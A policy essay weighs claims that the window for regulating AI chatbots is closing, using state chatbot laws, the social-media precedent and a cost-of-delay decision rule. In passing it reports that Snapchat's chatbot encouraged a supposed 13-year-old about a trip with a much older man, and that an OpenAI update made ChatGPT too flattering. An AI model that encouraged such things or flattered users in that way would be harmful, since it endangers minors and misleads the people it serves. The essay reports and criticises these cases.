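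The 2023 warnings gave a condition for the window closing, not a date. Harris and Raskin saw a chance to choose differently because companies hadn't yet built these models into everything. By that measure, much of the window has passed. Google has put Gemini into Gmail, Meta has put an assistant into WhatsApp, and about half of American adults use chatbots, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026) by the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises Virginia's legislature.

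Yet companies have since changed some of the features that worried Harris and Raskin. In their talk, Raskin posed as a 13-year-old and told Snapchat's chatbot about a romantic trip with a man 18 years older. The chatbot replied with encouragement. JCOTS reports that Snapchat has let parents switch the chatbot off since 2024. In 2025, about three years after launch, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its character chatbots, which had been the product's main feature. These changes may not be good enough, and the non-profit Common Sense Media still rates the big companies' chatbots as high risk or worse for young people. But the changes show that companies could still alter their products substantially after millions of people had started using them.

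The evidence on the race to intimacy is mixed. Among American teenagers, 59% have used ChatGPT and only 9% have used Character.AI, so the chatbot marketed on closeness is far less widely used. Among adults, 14% use chatbots for company or emotional support, which is many people but a small part of the market. Therapy and companionship have ranked first for two years running in a study of what people say online about their use of AI, but that method probably overstates how common such use is, since people are more likely to write about a chatbot that comforted them than one that helped with a spreadsheet. The protests over GPT-4o are better evidence for Harris and Raskin, because a small group's attachment was enough to make OpenAI restore a model.

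Harris's position has also moved. In 2023 he wanted action before AI became entangled with society, and in 2026 he said that it was very entangled but there was still time. Perhaps the window was longer than he first thought, or perhaps entanglement isn't what closes it. A warning can also help prevent what it warns about, so he wasn't necessarily wrong to raise the alarm just because governments can still act. But if he can say every few years that this is the last chance, the claim doesn't help a company or government decide what to do this year.

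In *The Narrow Path*, a TED talk from April 2025, Harris cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries phased out CFCs, as an example of acting just in time. The example also counts against claims of a short window. Manufacturers had been selling CFCs for about half a century, and whole industries relied on them, yet governments removed them within a couple of decades once the harm was clear and substitutes were available.

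Bruegel's argument about competition has held up fairly well. ChatGPT has lost market share, and subscribers switch between assistants quite readily. When Meta shut rival chatbots out of WhatsApp, authorities in Italy, Brazil and Brussels intervened, which fits Bruegel's exception for misuse of market power. But the same article says policymakers must deal "urgently" with privacy, intellectual property and high-risk uses of AI, so it doesn't support delaying regulation in general. It also doesn't address feature lock-in, which competition doesn't necessarily prevent.

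### How good is the comparison with social media?

Most of the warnings use social media as their example of society waiting too long to act. Harari and colleagues blame entanglement for the failure to correct social media's harms. JCOTS gives more ordinary reasons: companies made voluntary promises that didn't work and kept their data to themselves, while governments waited for scientific proof that came slowly. If JCOTS is right, acting may not have become much harder each year, even though governments failed to act for nearly two decades.

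American states began passing laws aimed specifically at social media only about three years ago. New Mexico has won a $375 million verdict against Meta for misleading people about safety, Meta and YouTube were found liable for addictive design in a California case, and more than 1,400 school districts have sued. None of this has changed how the platforms make money, so it is still unclear whether late action can undo the feature Harris blames most, a business model built on holding people's attention.

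Waiting also taught people less than they might have hoped. JCOTS notes that researchers still disagree about how much social media has harmed young people's mental health overall. A 2019 review of more than 80 earlier reviews and studies found only a small negative association, and much of the research was of poor quality. Harris treats the harm as settled, which the evidence doesn't justify. But the uncertainty also undermines the case for delay, because Collingridge's dilemma assumes that a technology's effects eventually become clear. Some effects of social media are still unclear, partly because outsiders couldn't get the data.

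The mechanisms differ too, because assistants lack the strong network effects of social networks. Advertising is a closer parallel, since it gives both kinds of company a reason to keep people using their products.

### Who gains from urgency, and who from delay

Campaigners need attention and donations, and both are easier to get when time seems short. Harris says he makes no money from the 2026 documentary he promotes, but his organisation's influence depends on people believing the problem is urgent. Smaller rivals, such as the chatbot startups that complained about WhatsApp in Brazil, can also gain from claims of urgency.

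Delay benefits companies that already earn money from a feature. JCOTS quotes the researchers Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias, who say that companies in several fields have used the difficulty of reaching scientific answers to delay accountability. A company can also benefit from an early rule that requires little, especially if it blocks stricter ones. The SAFE BOTs Act, proposed in Congress, would require chatbots to tell minors that they aren't human and would stop states from passing their own laws on the subjects it covers.

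When people who say the window is short stand to gain from being believed, their claim may still be true, but it is reasonable to ask which feature they expect to lock in, what would cause it, and what numbers support their timing. A company that wants more time should face the same questions. If it says it is too early to regulate, it should be able to say what evidence would change its mind and be willing to let outsiders collect that evidence.

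### What chatbot laws show about governments

Governments have moved much faster on chatbots than on social media. New York passed the first American law specifically on chatbots in 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's launch, and California followed the same year. In 2026, legislators in 34 states introduced around 100 chatbot bills, and 16 had become law by the end of July. States did this despite a White House executive order that discouraged them from regulating AI, though the order made an exception for child safety. Fortune reported in February that 26 states had some kind of AI law. This suggests that human political power still mattered to some extent in 2026.

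Most of these laws require measures that cost companies little to add. Chatbots must regularly tell users that they aren't human and refer people who show signs of suicidal thinking to help, and they can't pose as licensed doctors. Companies must report on safety. Some of the rules for minors also limit sexual content or manipulative design. None of the common provisions that JCOTS lists would greatly reduce a company's income. The laws are therefore good evidence that governments can still add safeguards, but weak evidence that they could remove advertising from free assistants or make companies give up a popular persona.

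The laws may be enforced less strictly than they are written. State attorneys general have to enforce them alongside all other consumer protection laws, usually with small budgets. Many states have no technical agency that can clarify vague phrases such as "reasonable efforts". Congress has passed no law on chatbots, although the House has approved a children's online safety bill that covers them.

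Early laws can also be copied before anyone knows whether they work. Many of the advocacy groups that first backed California's law withdrew their support after legislators changed it at the industry's request, including by exempting smart speakers and video games. At least seven other states then used the law as a model, and JCOTS warns that the long list of exemptions in such laws could leave mainstream chatbots uncovered. MacAskill and Davidson expected regulation to be path dependent, and this looks like an early example. Once companies have built their products to comply with one version in many states, they will probably resist a better one.

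The definitions show the problem Parson described. Many bills cover only "companion" chatbots, but JCOTS found that people get attached to general assistants too, and that the distinction isn't useful for policy. It recommends covering all chatbots and exempting those that can show they are low risk or that lack certain features, such as memory between conversations. It also wants legislators to review the results after a year, which makes the law easier to correct, as Collingridge wanted technology to be.

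### When acting early is worth the cost

A simple rule can help in deciding whether to act now or wait. It needs four estimates:

- c, the cost of changing the feature now
- C, the cost of changing it later
- h, the harm it does while everyone waits
- p, the chance that it proves harmful

Acting now costs c whatever happens. Waiting costs nothing if the feature turns out to be harmless. If it turns out to be harmful, society suffers h and then has to pay C to change it. The expected cost of waiting is therefore p × (C + h), and it makes sense to act now if:

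p × (C + h) > c

Suppose c is 10, C is 40 and h is 10, all in the same units. If the feature is harmful, waiting leads to a loss of 50. A 20% chance of losing 50 is as bad as a certain loss of 10, so changing the feature now is worthwhile if the chance that it is harmful is above 20%, even if it is probably harmless.

That result depends heavily on C, the number that none of the warnings supplies.

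| Cost of changing later (C) | Act now if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|
| 10 (no more than now) | 50% |
| 15 | 40% |
| 40 | 20% |
| 90 | 10% |

If a campaigner says that C is 40 when it is really 15, people will act on a 25% chance of harm when they should wait. A company that wants delay is tempted to say that fixing the problem later will always be no harder than fixing it now. Readers can partly check both claims against how hard past reversals have been. For example, OpenAI took days to undo an update that made ChatGPT too flattering, but Google spent four years trying to remove third-party cookies and gave up.

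C also has an upper limit in this calculation. If changing a feature later would cost 40 but keeping it would do only 25 worth of further harm, people should keep it. Waiting then costs at most 25 + 10 = 35, and the threshold rises from 20% to about 29%. Even when it is too late to fix a feature, the cost is limited to the further harm it does, which may be large or small.

The alternative to acting now is usually to wait a while and decide again. Suppose the cost of changing a feature will rise from 10 to 15 over the next year, and the feature, if harmful, would do harm equal to 2 in that time. If people will know by the end of the year whether it is harmful, acting now makes sense only if the chance of harm is above 59%. So people who claim a decision is urgent should estimate both the harm another year would bring and the rise in the cost of change. But waiting is worthwhile only if people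 use the year to learn whether the feature is harmful. If nobody runs a trial or collects data, they will face the same decision next year, when the change will cost more.

The rule leaves out the benefits of a feature that turns out to be good. If changing a good feature now would also give up benefits worth 5, the threshold rises from 20% to about 27%. The rule also assumes that the decision-maker bears all the consequences. A company that earns money from a feature while its users suffer the harm will use a much smaller h than a government should.

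### Cheap steps that keep a choice open

A third option is to take a small step now that reduces the cost of a later change. Suppose this step costs 1 and cuts the cost of changing later from 40 to 20, with the other numbers as before. The table shows the expected cost of each option.

| Chance of harm | Change the feature now | Wait | Take the cheap step, then wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 1 | 1.6 |
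| 10% | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 25% | 10 | 12.5 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 10 | 25 | 16 |

Under the campaigner's estimate of C, the small step is the best choice when the chance of harm is between 5% and 30%. The case for it is also less sensitive to exaggeration. If C is really 15 and the step halves it, the step is still the best choice between about 13% and 51%. So for someone who thinks a feature has a 20% or 25% chance of being harmful, the step is the best choice under either estimate. This is the strongest argument for acting early on weak evidence, and it doesn't depend on a window being about to close.

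Some inexpensive measures make a feature easier to change later, such as letting users export memories or keeping an old interface running while developers move to a new one. A message every three hours saying that the chatbot isn't human may help some users, but it doesn't make a persona easier to change. Reports of serious incidents help by showing sooner whether a feature is harmful. One of the bills that Virginia considered in 2026 would have required companies to report within 15 days any deaths, suicide attempts or psychiatric emergencies linked to a chatbot.

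Some of these steps are cheap only for now. A law banning ads in ChatGPT's answers would cost OpenAI very little in 2026, but much more if the company came to depend on income from those ads.
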